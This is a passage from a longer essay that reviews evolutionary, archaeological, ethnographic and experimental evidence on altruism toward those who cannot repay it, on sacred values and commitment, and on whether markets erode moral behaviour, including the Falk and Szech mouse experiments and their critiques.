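A machine that learns from numerical rewards can behave the same way even if every reward is lowered by the same amount. Suppose an agent must work for ten steps and can earn a total of 20 points by one method or 50 by another. If its designer subtracts 10 points from every step, the totals become −80 and −50. The second method is still better by 30 points, so the agent makes the same choice. Nobody knows whether points above zero feel pleasant to such an agent and points below zero feel unpleasant, but if they do, it would do the job equally well whether it was happy or miserable.

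That result holds only if the job has a fixed length. If an agent could stop early and score zero from then on, it would quit a job in which every step lost it points. Its employer would then have a reason to keep the work pleasant, though the employer could instead remove the option to quit.

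## Fossil, cross-cultural and survey evidence on care for those who cannot repay it

Nobody knows whether conscious experience puts its holders at a disadvantage, but nursing a paralysed stranger clearly takes food and time that the nurse could have spent on her own family. People do it even though the patient will never repay them. How much competition threatens this kind of care depends partly on why it exists. The threat is much smaller if the care benefits the helper in ways that are easy to miss than if selection has merely failed to remove the habit.

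### What kinship and repayment explain

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton showed how selection can favour helping relatives. A gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

Here c is the helper's loss of reproductive success, b is the recipient's gain, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the probability that the recipient has inherited the same rare gene from a shared ancestor, which is a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins. Someone who gives up one unit of reproductive success should help a sibling who gains more than two, or a cousin who gains more than eight. For an unrelated stranger, r is close to zero, so no realistic benefit is large enough.

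Some care within families fails the same test. Under Hamilton's rule, help to a relative counts as a benefit only if it increases the number of descendants that relative leaves. A daughter who nurses her dying father comforts him but usually does not increase that number.

The other standard explanation is direct reciprocity, in which the recipient returns the favour later. It kept Millidge's two traders honest, but it cannot explain care for someone who can never return a favour.

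### Rival explanations

Care for the helpless may be a by-product of care for children. In a small band, a crying infant was usually a parent's own or a neighbour's, so parents who responded without checking whose it was rarely wasted much effort. If this is right, we would expect people to care most for whatever looks and sounds like an infant, even if it is unrelated to them and others need help more.

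Alger describes a broader disposition that could have evolved in small groups. In her work with Weibull on dealings between strangers, selection favours people who give some weight to how they would fare if everyone acted as they do. The weight equals the probability that someone with a rare trait meets another person who inherited it from the same ancestor. That probability is above zero wherever people tend to stay near their birthplace, and she notes that human ancestors lived for a couple of million years in groups of 5 to 150 adults with limited migration. Someone with this disposition would help a neighbour with a broken back because she would want the same help if she broke hers. But because she judges the rule by her own prospects, she has little reason to help someone with a disability that only arises before birth, unless her children might have it.

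Helping may also earn people a good reputation. People choose whom to marry and trade with, and kindness to someone who cannot repay it may be an especially convincing sign of a good partner. If so, we would expect people to help more when others are watching, and to favour recipients whom those others care about.

Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members were ready to aid one another would defeat other tribes. Selection between groups can favour a trait that puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group, but only if the groups differ enough and do not mix too much. This theory predicts generosity towards members but little towards outsiders. Even among members, it more easily explains care for a wounded fighter who will recover than care for one who will not, unless the others fight better when they know that nobody will abandon them.

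In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. He argues that altruism began with relatives and allies, but that people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else. Once they give reasons that others can accept, they may notice that the same reasons apply to foreigners and animals. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. On his account, people can come to care about beings with nothing to offer them if they follow the argument and act on it.

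### Not knowing whether you will meet again

In economic experiments, people often give money to anonymous strangers they do not expect to deal with again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that selection would produce such generosity even if only reciprocity mattered. People cannot be certain that a meeting is the last one, and cheating someone who comes back can lose them years of cooperation, which is a much greater loss than one gift wasted on someone who never returns.

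They tested this with populations of 500 simulated agents over 10,000 generations. Each agent met a partner for either a single exchange or a series, and saw an imperfect clue about which it was. It then either cheated throughout or cooperated for as long as its partner did. Each act of cooperation gave the recipient three times what the giver lost. At the start, agents who concluded they were in a single exchange almost never cooperated. In one setting, a series lasted ten rounds on average and that conclusion was wrong 16% of the time. Agents who reached it still evolved to cooperate 96% of the time.

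A rough calculation shows why. Suppose giving takes 1 unit from the giver and the partner is willing to cooperate. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns 20 and cheating earns 3, a difference of 17. In a single exchange, cooperating earns 2 and cheating earns 3. A 16% chance of gaining 17 is worth 2.72, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.84 from an 84% chance of losing 1. Cooperating stops being worthwhile when the chance of a ten-round series falls below one in 18.

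That threshold also limits the explanation. A traveller might return, but a nurse knows that a man in the last week of his life will not. Delton and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to feel generous even when they see no prospect of gain. If so, the care he receives is another by-product, this time of trade.

Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, rejects the explanation even for ordinary strangers, and thinks the model better demonstrates the benefits of a norm-following psychology. The simulations are weakened by the rule that an agent who began by cheating had to go on cheating. If it could have made amends, it would have lost much less from a mistaken first refusal.

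### Injured and disabled Neanderthals

Bones give some idea of how old such care might be. In 1957, Ralph Solecki's team found the skeleton of a Neanderthal man, known as Shanidar 1, in a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. A blow had damaged the left side of his face and probably blinded his left eye. His right arm was withered and missing its lower part. He also limped, and growths in his ear canals probably left him nearly deaf. Yet his injuries had healed long before he died, and he lived to an advanced age for a Neanderthal.

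Archaeologists infer care from such a skeleton by working out what the person could not have done and whether he could have survived alone. Lorna Tilley developed this reasoning into a systematic method, in which researchers diagnose the condition, then estimate how it affected daily life and what help the person would have needed.

But Shanidar 1 may have been able to repay his helpers. He could have minded children or shared what he knew, and heavy wear on his front teeth suggests he used them to grip things.

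A young child is a better test of care for those who cannot repay it. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of a Neanderthal child's skull from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The inner ear had several malformations. One channel was 3.4 millimetres wide, against an average of less than half a millimetre in six other Neanderthals. The child would have had severe hearing loss and frequent attacks of vertigo. Of the six syndromes considered, only Down syndrome fitted all the malformations. The child nevertheless lived for at least six years.

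The Cova Negra child lived a long time compared with other known cases. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18*, a survey of ancient DNA from 9,855 people, found or confirmed seven cases of Down syndrome, and none of the seven lived past 16 months. A wild chimpanzee with the condition lived for 23 months while her elder sister helped their mother, and died after the sister stopped. Conde-Valverde and colleagues infer that the Cova Negra mother must have had help too, because Neanderthals moved often and she could hardly have cared for such a child alone.

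The evidence is weak. The fragment came from a disturbed, undated layer that contained tools from different periods. A statistical comparison of the ear canals assigned it to Neanderthals with 94% probability. The diagnosis is based on one small piece of bone.

Some sceptics doubt that skeletons can show care at all. Katherine Dettwyler argued in 1991 that a disabled person's survival does not show that others supported them, let alone out of compassion. David DeGusta pointed out that other primates survive serious injuries and tooth loss without anyone feeding them. The record is also biased, because people whom the group abandoned may have died before their bones healed, leaving no sign of the abandonment.

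Even if the band cared for the Cova Negra child, we cannot learn why from the fossil. The band's members were probably relatives, and by helping the mother they helped someone who could help them in return. The find is better evidence about when such care might have begun. If the diagnosis and the inference of care are right, it began before farming, wealth or moral philosophy.

### The Ik during and after a famine

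The most famous claim that hardship destroys care concerns the Ik, a small ethnic group in the mountains of northeastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull worked among them between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he called them loveless, described parents abandoning children, and attributed this to a culture of selfishness produced by scarcity. He proposed rounding them up and scattering them in groups of about ten. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked there in 1983, sometimes felt he was dealing with an entirely different people from the one Turnbull had described.

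*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) combined fieldwork with a simple game in which each of 120 adults received 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage, and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the community. In the plain version, they gave 23% on average. Seventeen similar studies elsewhere had averaged 35%, and their spread suggested that the next result would fall between 19% and 52%. The Ik average was near the bottom of that range, which is so wide that falling within it is only weak evidence that the Ik resemble the other groups.

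Describing the recipient as needy, perhaps old and hungry, did not significantly increase gifts. Gifts rose only when the researchers also asked about the earth spirits, which many Ik believe punish people who do not share. With 30 players in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of need alone. Still, the game offers little support for care that expects nothing, since the version that increased gifts reminded players of a penalty.

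In daily life, the Ik consider it normal to share more in the dry months they call the hunger season. One man explained that anyone who kept his granary to himself would still run out, and then nobody would share with him. Sharing for that reason is closer to insurance than to charity. In simulations that Townsend and colleagues cite, giving to whoever is in need pools risk better than lending that requires repayment, especially when supplies are unpredictable. But the community also permanently took in a widow and her baby daughter from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often attack the Ik.

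Turnbull's visit coincided with the drought and famine of 1965 and 1966, which killed several of the children and elders he knew. Townsend and colleagues conclude that starving people had lost the physical capacity to cooperate, and that sharing recovered completely within 50 years. Nobody had measured sharing before the famine, and Heine found many errors in Turnbull's account, so the size of both the collapse and the recovery is uncertain. The Ik were poor before the famine and are poor now, so their generosity does not seem to depend on being well off, though it may depend on having enough to eat.

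### Happier countries

Comparisons between countries suggest that altruism depends on more than wealth. *Global Variation in Subjective Well-Being Predicts Seven Forms of Altruism* (Rhoads et al., 2021) compiled national figures on behaviour such as giving money, helping strangers, donating bone marrow and treating animals humanely, covering 48 to 152 countries depending on the behaviour. Countries that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and their people tended to be more satisfied with their lives. The link with well-being remained after the researchers controlled for national wealth, health, education and shared cultural history.

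Altruistic kidney donation, a more demanding case, follows the same pattern. It is more common in the parts of the United States where well-being is higher, according to *Geographical Differences in Subjective Well-Being Predict Extraordinary Altruism*. *Subjective Well-Being and Prosociality Around the Globe* (Kushlev, Radosic and Diener, 2021) also links individuals' well-being to giving and helping, using Gallup surveys of almost 1.8 million people in 163 countries.

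None of this shows that happiness makes people generous, since helping may make people happy, or honest government might increase both happiness and generosity. Weiss-Sidi and Riemer (2023), in *Help others—be happy?*, argue that helping makes people happier in individualist cultures, which were also the more altruistic ones in the seven-behaviour data. Some of the measures also depend on wealth in ways that statistical controls may not remove. For example, people can't donate bone marrow where no hospital can collect it. Poor countries such as Liberia and Sierra Leone have ranked near the top when surveys instead ask people whether they have recently helped a stranger.

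These comparisons also show only where generous people live at one time. They don't show whether generous people or countries later fall behind, which matters most for competition.

### Pets

Pets are the most familiar recipients of care they cannot return in kind. People once kept cats to catch mice and dogs to guard houses, and both still provide company. But few owners stop feeding an old dog when it is no longer useful, and some pay for operations that cost far more than a new animal. Owners do not expect their pets to nurse them in return, and reputation explains little of this care because most of it happens at home, where few others see it.

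The psychologist John Archer argued in 1997 that pets exploit feelings that evolved for human relationships, especially those between parents and children. He compared pets to cuckoos, whose chicks exploit the feeding instincts of smaller birds. Reed warblers are more likely to reject a strange egg where cuckoos are common. Misdirected care can persist while it is rare or does little harm to the carer, but once it does serious harm, selection may refine the instinct and eliminate the mistakes.

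Fear can end this care much faster. The historian Hilda Kean estimates that Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs killed in the first week of the Second World War, roughly a quarter of the city's total. No bombs had fallen on London, and no law required the killing. Most owners kept their animals, and many of those who didn't believed they were sparing them something worse.

### Security and threat

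Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call inclusive morality, which extends concern to outsiders, a "luxury good". In their view, it becomes widespread and stable only when people are fairly safe from violence, disease and ruthless competition between groups. It recedes when those dangers return or when enough people believe they have, so politicians can destroy it by raising a false alarm. In Nazi Germany, a manual told teachers to instil the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

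In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2016) argue that people develop a morality that excludes outsiders in response to signs of threat while growing up, and that evolution did not fix human beings as either narrow or generous. If so, a generation that grew up under threat might keep its narrower morality long after the danger had passed.

Their argument about strangers resembles the one by Delton and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion. Treating a dangerous stranger as harmless could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one only means missing an opportunity, so selection should favour suspicion. Both arguments can be right because they concern different mistakes. People may have evolved to be generous to strangers who seem safe and to stop quickly when they seem dangerous. Helpless people seldom look dangerous, which may be one reason propagandists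 compare the people they want to exclude to rats and germs.

Critics of this theory object that if concern for outsiders is stable only among secure people, it will fail in wars and epidemics, when outsiders need it most. Others ask how people could come to care about outsiders for the outsiders' own sake if human altruism is basically parochial, as Buchanan and Powell grant.

The Ik also don't fit the theory neatly, since they share more when food runs short and took in two members of a hostile people while still living behind palisades. Perhaps ordinary scarcity harms inclusion less than Buchanan and Powell suggest, though two refugees are a very small sample. Security doesn't guarantee inclusion either, as the treatment of farm animals in rich and peaceful countries shows.

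If the theory is broadly right, concern for outsiders depends on people having resources to spare, and fierce competition would threaten it by leaving them less to spare and making outsiders look like enemies.

### When help earns no credit

If nobody were watching, or nobody admired helping this kind of recipient, care that depends on reputation would stop or shift to more fashionable recipients.

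Generosity that comes from uncertainty about who can repay it would survive without an audience, but it would shrink if people learned to predict accurately who could. Insurers with good medical records already make a similar prediction when they decide whom to cover. Mutual insurance like that of the Ik doesn't depend on admiration either, but it protects people only against misfortunes that the other members also fear. Care that helps a group compete with others lasts as long as the group needs it, and a group might no longer need it to reassure soldiers if machines replaced them.

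Tenderness that began as a by-product of parenthood is safer in the short run because it needs neither credit nor repayment. If it is largely genetic and only slightly reduces reproduction, selection would take thousands of years to make it rare. Institutions can bypass it much sooner, as when a hospital manager works only from a budget and never sees the patients who would have moved him.

Only reasoned concern could extend to farmed fish, which have no appealing faces and cannot repay help. It also has the least to sustain it, because each generation has to find the argument convincing again and those who act on it have to use whatever resources they can spare.

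## Experiments on sacred values and moral commitment

A people who hold a mountain sacred don't need a new argument against each mining offer, because they refuse to consider any. This may make a sacred value last longer than a reasoned concern, but it also seems to put its holders at a disadvantage, since they turn down good offers along with bad ones. The economist Robert Frank argued, however, that refusing to bargain can make people better off, because it changes how others treat them.

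### How refusing to calculate can pay

People who blush when they lie suffer when the blush gives them away, but an employer would do well to hire one to run a distant shop where nobody can check the till. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled which tastes would help people in such situations. The useful tastes commit people to actions that will later look unattractive, such as handing over the day's takings.

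Anger can make threats credible, just as guilt makes promises credible. Suppose a farmer owns a field worth 200 units, and recovering it in court would cost 300. If he considers only the money, he won't sue, and a neighbour who knows this will take the field. If the neighbour knows that anger would make the farmer sue anyway, he leaves the field alone, and the farmer never has to sue. This protection depends on the farmer being unable to suppress his anger when suing would lose him money.

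### A game of trust

Suppose a lender has 10 units of money and a borrower has none. If she lends him the money, his business turns it into 30 units. He can then return 15 and keep 15, or keep all 30. They will never meet again, and she can't recover the money in court.

| What happens | Lender ends with | Borrower ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 0 |
| Loan, and he repays | 15 | 15 |
| Loan, and he disappears | 0 | 30 |

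If lenders can see who is honest, they lend only to honest borrowers, who earn 15 each. Selfish borrowers earn nothing even if they promise to repay, because lenders don't believe them. Yet any borrower holding the 30 units would gain another 15 by disappearing without repaying.

If lenders can't see who is honest, they have to go by how common honesty is. A loan returns an average of 15 multiplied by the share of borrowers who are honest, so lending beats keeping the 10 units only if more than two thirds are honest. Above that share, everybody gets a loan, and selfish borrowers earn 30 while honest ones earn 15. The selfish multiply until lending stops, after which neither kind of borrower earns anything. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, say that research on evolving preferences commonly finds a similar result, that selection never favours generosity over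 material self-interest when people meet at random and cannot see one another's preferences.

Most real signs of character are imperfect. Suppose that 80% of honest borrowers have an open manner and 20% of selfish borrowers can imitate it. If half of all borrowers are honest, 80% of those who show the open manner are honest, so lenders accept them and reject the rest. Honest borrowers then average 12 units and selfish ones average 6. But a selfish borrower who gets a loan takes twice what an honest one keeps, so the honest borrowers' advantage disappears once 40% of selfish borrowers can imitate the open manner, which is half the rate among honest borrowers.

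Cheats would persist even if nobody got better at faking an open manner. Once about 89% of borrowers were honest, lenders would gain by lending even to people without that manner, and cheats would profit again. If fewer than a third were honest, an open manner would not be enough to get anyone a loan, so a few honest newcomers could not establish themselves.

Biologists expect a signal to stay honest only if sending it benefits honest senders and not dishonest ones. *Cooperating to show that you care* applies this condition to promises and threats. A blush meets the condition as long as liars can't control their faces. But a liar who could control his face would do very well, so selection favours better liars, and then people who are better at detecting them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* notes that this arms race could end in a standoff or give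 one side an advantage.

### Can people spot a cheat?

Frank tested part of his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. Groups of three strangers talked for up to half an hour and could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each person then played a *prisoner's dilemma* with each of the others, choosing whether to cooperate or cheat (*defect*), the same choice Millidge's two traders faced. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Participants were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection. Their accuracy in predicting defection was about twice what would be expected by chance.

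Judging people at these rates would not make honesty more profitable in the lending game. The rates imply that about 89% of cooperators were taken for cooperators, but so were about 60% of defectors. If lenders judged borrowers this accurately, honest borrowers would average about 13 units and cheats about 18. Honest borrowers would earn more only if a cheat gained less than about one and a half times as much from a loan as an honest borrower did.

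The result has held up in some later experiments but not in others. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, report that one later team replicated it even after leaving out people who had openly said they would defect. But they point out that when players know about the game and can discuss it, the task becomes catching liars. People usually meet a future partner before either knows what temptation is coming.

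Their own experiment gave no such warning. They put 105 students into same-sex groups of three strangers. They filmed each group talking for ten minutes and only then announced the game. Each student could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive $6. If both transferred, each earned $6, while a student who kept the money and received a transfer earned $9. Students earned another dollar for each correct guess about what the others had done.

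Students cooperated in 66% of their choices, but their guesses about one another were no better than chance. People who watched the films did little better. Only viewers who did not yet know about the game judged accurately, and only when judging members of the opposite sex. An earlier experiment had linked four gestures, such as crossing the arms and touching the face, to less generous play. Manson and colleagues coded the same gestures and found they predicted nothing.

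The students cooperated more with partners who had attractive faces, and did not respond mainly to signs of honesty. So people can sometimes recognise a cheat after a long talk about the game, but there is little evidence that they can after ordinary small talk. Friends and long-standing colleagues know much more about each other, so Frank's argument is more plausible for them than for strangers.

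### Helping without checking the cost

A person can also show commitment by not asking how much a favour will take. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a condition under which this benefits the person. Suppose a friendship is worth 1 unit a day to Ann and always has a 90% chance of lasting another day, so its total value to her is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 units. Each day her friend asks a favour. She would gain 1 unit by refusing on 95% of days and 40 units on the other 5%.

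If Ann checks before she helps, she will refuse on the five hard days, because the 40 units she gains by refusing are worth more to her than the whole friendship. Her friend may lose more on those days than he gains on all the others, in which case he is better off leaving as soon as he catches her checking. If she never checks, refusing would gain her only 2.95 units on average, so she does better to help blindly and keep the friend. But if refusing a hard favour gained her 240 units instead of 40, the average would be 12.95, and helping blindly would no longer be the better choice. Refusing to calculate is therefore an advantage only if large temptations are rare enough for their size.

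Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether people try to impress others by helping without calculating the cost. In one online experiment, participants could look up exactly how much helping would cost them before they decided. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. People who helped this way seemed more trustworthy to observers and also behaved more trustworthily.

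Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one central result from each of 26 papers, including the one by Jordan and colleagues. For that paper, they used 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, and found no significant effect. It was one of 12 papers whose results failed to replicate, and across those 12 the new effects averaged about 3% of the original size. The replication did not test Jordan and colleagues' other findings, but there is now much weaker support for the claim that people help blindly for the sake of an audience.

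A related claim, that people cooperate more when they have less time to think, also lacks strong support. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, found results consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation. The argument about Ann may still be correct, because it concerns friends who deal with each other for years, while the people in these experiments were strangers who interacted for a few minutes.

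### Taboo trade-offs

Some of the clearest evidence that observers dislike calculation comes from research on sacred values. In a 2000 study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a small boy or on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose the boy. In another version, where he had to choose between two sick children, participants thought better of him if he took a long time.

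Tetlock calls the exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one a *taboo trade-off*. His results suggest that people might protect a sacred value by refusing even to discuss trading it, because others may think less of them for hesitating. The results also explain how a reputation for refusing could be useful. Parents choosing a hospital might prefer one where nobody would even consider whether to save their child or pay for a new roof.

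Someone still has to weigh lives against money. A hospital that spends its last million on one transplant may be unable to treat ten other patients, and a rival that privately compares costs will save more lives with the same money. Tetlock's participants judged a fictional hospital administrator and did not have to make such decisions themselves. Tetlock has also argued that people often accept a trade once someone describes it as one moral good against another, so values that sound absolute may be more flexible in practice. An institution might keep its reputation for moral commitment by calculating in private and talking about lives in public, in which case skilled speakers would earn that reputation as well as committed people.

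### Offering money for holy land

Refusing to trade sacred values has its most serious consequences in wars. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports that offers to buy such values provoke moral outrage. Sacred values can also be secular, and *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* gives the nation as an example.

In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and two colleagues published experiments with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal in which their own side gave up something important, such as land or the refugees' claim to return. Some deals also included material benefits. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the benefits increased anger and support for violent opposition. Opposition softened when the other side instead made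 a painful symbolic concession, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own.

Refusing to sell can help in bargaining, because people who understand the refusal won't bother with low offers and must concede something that matters to get an agreement. But Ginges and his colleagues measured reactions to imaginary deals, and those reactions are weak evidence of whether people who refuse end up with more.

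Other studies of the same conflict found more room for bargaining. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about the components of 256 possible deals, and calculated that both groups preferred 55 of them to the existing situation. The most popular deals offered practical gains such as freedom of movement, but also included access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. According to *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, information about a future threat to democracy could also change attitudes among non-religious Israelis. Many people in a sacred conflict still weigh practical gains and losses, even if offering money backfires with the most committed.

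The most committed people may matter more in combat than in surveys. In 2017, Ángel Gómez and colleagues published studies of front-line fighters against Islamic State in Iraq and of more than 6,000 people online in Spain. People were most willing to make sacrifices when they held values they would not negotiate and felt completely at one with a group. Some fighters would put those values before their families. They also thought that a side's spiritual strength mattered more than its material strength. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research in this tradition, warns that trying to buy off such fighters could backfire.

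Interviews at the front miss anyone who has already run away, and the Spanish participants only said what they would do. Brain imaging gives some independent support. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes two studies in which brain areas involved in deliberation were less active when participants considered fighting for sacred values than for ordinary ones. This fits Frank's idea that commitment blocks calculation, but both studies recruited people with extreme views, so the finding may not apply to people with more moderate views.

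None of this shows that fighters with sacred values win. Islamic State had many followers who were willing to die for it, yet by 2019 it had lost all the territory it held in Iraq and Syria. A fighter who dies gains nothing from his reputation, though his group may. A reputation for never backing down deters only opponents who weigh what they could lose. If two peoples hold the same mountain sacred, neither can frighten the other off, and each may lose more in the war than it could ever have earned from the mountain. The advantage of such commitment therefore shrinks as it becomes more common.

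### Cruel causes gain as much as kind ones

Frank's argument depends on whether other people believe a commitment is real, and they can believe this of a bad commitment as easily as a good one. The farmer's rage would protect a stolen field as well as one he had bought. A gangster who never betrays his friends is useful to other criminals because they can trust him, just as an honest manager is useful to an employer.

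*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people decide whom to trust by watching who contributes to a common project. A contribution earns trust if it requires a sacrifice that an untrustworthy person would be unwilling to make. The conditions for trust do not depend on the project's benefit to the public, so the result is the same when that benefit is zero, as with some displays of loyalty. A gang could therefore learn as much about a recruit by making him burn his own money as a charity could learn from his donation.

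Some causes have an advantage because of their content. A commitment to honesty makes a person a better partner for almost everyone, while a commitment to revenge appeals only to allies. But this favours honesty and fairness towards people who can offer something in return. A commitment to strangers who can offer nothing has to compete with every other way of proving reliability, including feuds and loyalty oaths. Religious communities may similarly gain from burdensome rituals, even if the rituals help nobody outside.

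A visible commitment to be kind can also attract cheats, who will look for someone they know will help whatever happens. Ao and Wu model people who can bind themselves to cooperate through an AI agent that is unable to do anything else. Their example uses the same payoffs as Millidge's two traders. If more than one person in six is willing to cooperate with others who cooperate, some of them bind themselves and selfish players exploit them. Selection then reduces the share of willing people to one in six, at which point nobody binds themselves any more.

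The loss can disappear if people can refuse to deal with anyone who has not made the same commitment. In one possible outcome, even selfish people make the commitment, because nobody will deal with them otherwise, and they gain no advantage over the rest. The same condition protected the honest borrower, who did well because lenders could turn the others away. Someone who cares for the helpless can't use this protection fully, since helping only those who help others would exclude the people she most wants to help.

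### Private virtue and better checks

People whose conscience worked only in front of an audience would get all the benefits of trust with fewer of the sacrifices. Frank's theory depends on such hypocrisy being difficult. If the guilt that makes a manager blush at an interview also troubles him when he is alone with the till, selection for visible guilt preserves private honesty as a by-product. But selection preserves only the display of guilt if people can switch the feeling on and off. The first experiments by Jordan and colleagues suggested that people calculate more when nobody can see them, which would be evidence against private virtue, but the failed replication makes even that finding uncertain.

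Better ways of checking could make the emotion unnecessary. Suppose the borrower must leave a deposit worth 20 units, which he loses if he disappears. Cheating now leaves him with 10 units and repaying leaves him with 15, so a selfish borrower repays too, and lenders no longer care who is honest. Bostrom's argument that auditors could replace costly display also applies here, since an audit of the till would replace the manager's blush as evidence of whether he is honest.

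Honest people lose nothing directly when this happens, because they and selfish people now earn the same. But honesty no longer has the advantage that sustained it, so like any neutral trait it can disappear by drift. Its loss would matter wherever deposits and audits don't reach. After relying on cameras in every shop for a century, a society might have few people left whom it could trust without them.

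Checks can also help honest people when their character is hard to see. In the lending game, a cheap and accurate test of character would restore the advantage that honest people lost to imitators, so they would again be rewarded for having a conscience. A new technology that only controls what people do would not have this effect. Requiring a deposit, for example, makes a borrower's conscience irrelevant to the loan.

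### Which commitments pay for themselves

Refusing bribes, keeping promises and standing by friends are the commitments most likely to give their holders an advantage even though they look costly. People want partners who behave this way, and over years of dealing with someone they have a fair chance of finding out whether that person does. Even these commitments can stop being an advantage in a large anonymous market, or when a single betrayal would bring in enough money to retire on.

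Treating the mountain as holy can both help and hurt its people. If they are known for fighting to the last for it, a calculating neighbour may decide that the ore isn't worth a war. This protects them from losing the mountain by force, but they still go without the ore. A rival who mines his own mountain grows richer, and may one day be strong enough not to fear the fight. The commitment leaves the mountain's people better off only if the attacks it prevents would have taken more than the unmined ore is worth.

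Beauty gives a seller an advantage when it is evidence of something customers want but can't check. A cabinetmaker who polishes the backs of drawers may win orders from people who can't judge the joints, because someone careful with hidden surfaces was probably careful with the rest. A machine that could test the joints would end that advantage. A melody played in an empty room brings no such advantage, and neither does a rite that outsiders don't know about, unless it makes the people who perform it more reliable or better able to work together.

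Sacred duties to animals, the dead or people not yet born mostly still use up their holders' resources without giving them an advantage. Keeping these duties can show that someone sticks to a principle, but so can keeping many duties that are less demanding or more useful to a partner. The dead can't refuse to trade with those who neglect them, and an animal can't choose a kinder farmer. Unless living people who share these duties reward others for keeping them, the holders have to support them with resources they gain in other ways.

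## Experiments on moral behaviour in markets and votes

In May 2012, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether trading makes people less willing to give up money to save a mouse, which can't repay them. They offered 787 people in Bonn money in exchange for a mouse's death and showed them a video of mice suffocating in gas. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, and the experimenters bought and housed every mouse that a participant saved.

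Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 or save the mouse. Others were paired as buyer and seller and bargained over how to split €20. If they agreed, they received the money and the mouse died; otherwise, they received nothing and the mouse lived. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes a third condition in which seven buyers and nine sellers could all trade with one another.

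Of those who decided alone, 45.9% took the money, while 72.2% of sellers in pairs and 75.9% of sellers in the larger market accepted €10 or less. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) adds that the price in the larger market was about €5, and that trading had no similar effect on how people valued store credit, which raises no moral question. Falk and Szech concluded in *Morals and Markets* (2013) that markets erode moral values.

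### Trading or repetition

The conditions differed in more than whether people traded. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) points out that people who decided alone did so once and were certain to receive the money. Traders played ten rounds, but the experimenters paid out for only one, picked at random, so an agreement in any one round had only a 10% chance of counting. Traders also shared the decision with someone else, which may have made each feel less responsible.

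Breyer and Weimann also think Falk and Szech labelled the wrong condition a "market". A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices and doesn't bargain, much like the people who decided alone. If one counts dead mice instead of the prices people would accept, the gap almost disappears, at 45.9% for people deciding alone and 47.7% for pairs.

Falk and Szech argue that this comparison hides the effect. If traders had been as reluctant as people deciding alone, both members of a pair would have accepted €10 only about 21% of the time (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann reply that this figure is too low, because a seller who insists on €14 can still make a deal with a buyer who will accept €4. They don't calculate the right figure, so the similar death rates don't settle the question.

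Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the effects of trading and repetition separately. Students in Zurich could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough to pay for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained over the money and others decided without bargaining, either once or ten times. The table gives the share who accepted 10 francs or less.

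| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one, as Falk and Szech in effect did, reproduces their result almost exactly. But bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same.

Part of the increase over ten rounds arises because both teams scored people by the lowest amount they accepted in any round. Someone with an independent 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median round instead, about 57% accepted 10 francs or less, with or without bargaining. That is still more than the 41% who did so in a single round. One possible reason is that people treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

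### When someone else would trade anyway

In their reply to Luetge and Rusch (2013), *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, Falk and Szech suggested that trading might weaken morals because traders see others trading, share the guilt, and can tell themselves that if they refuse, somebody else will take the deal.

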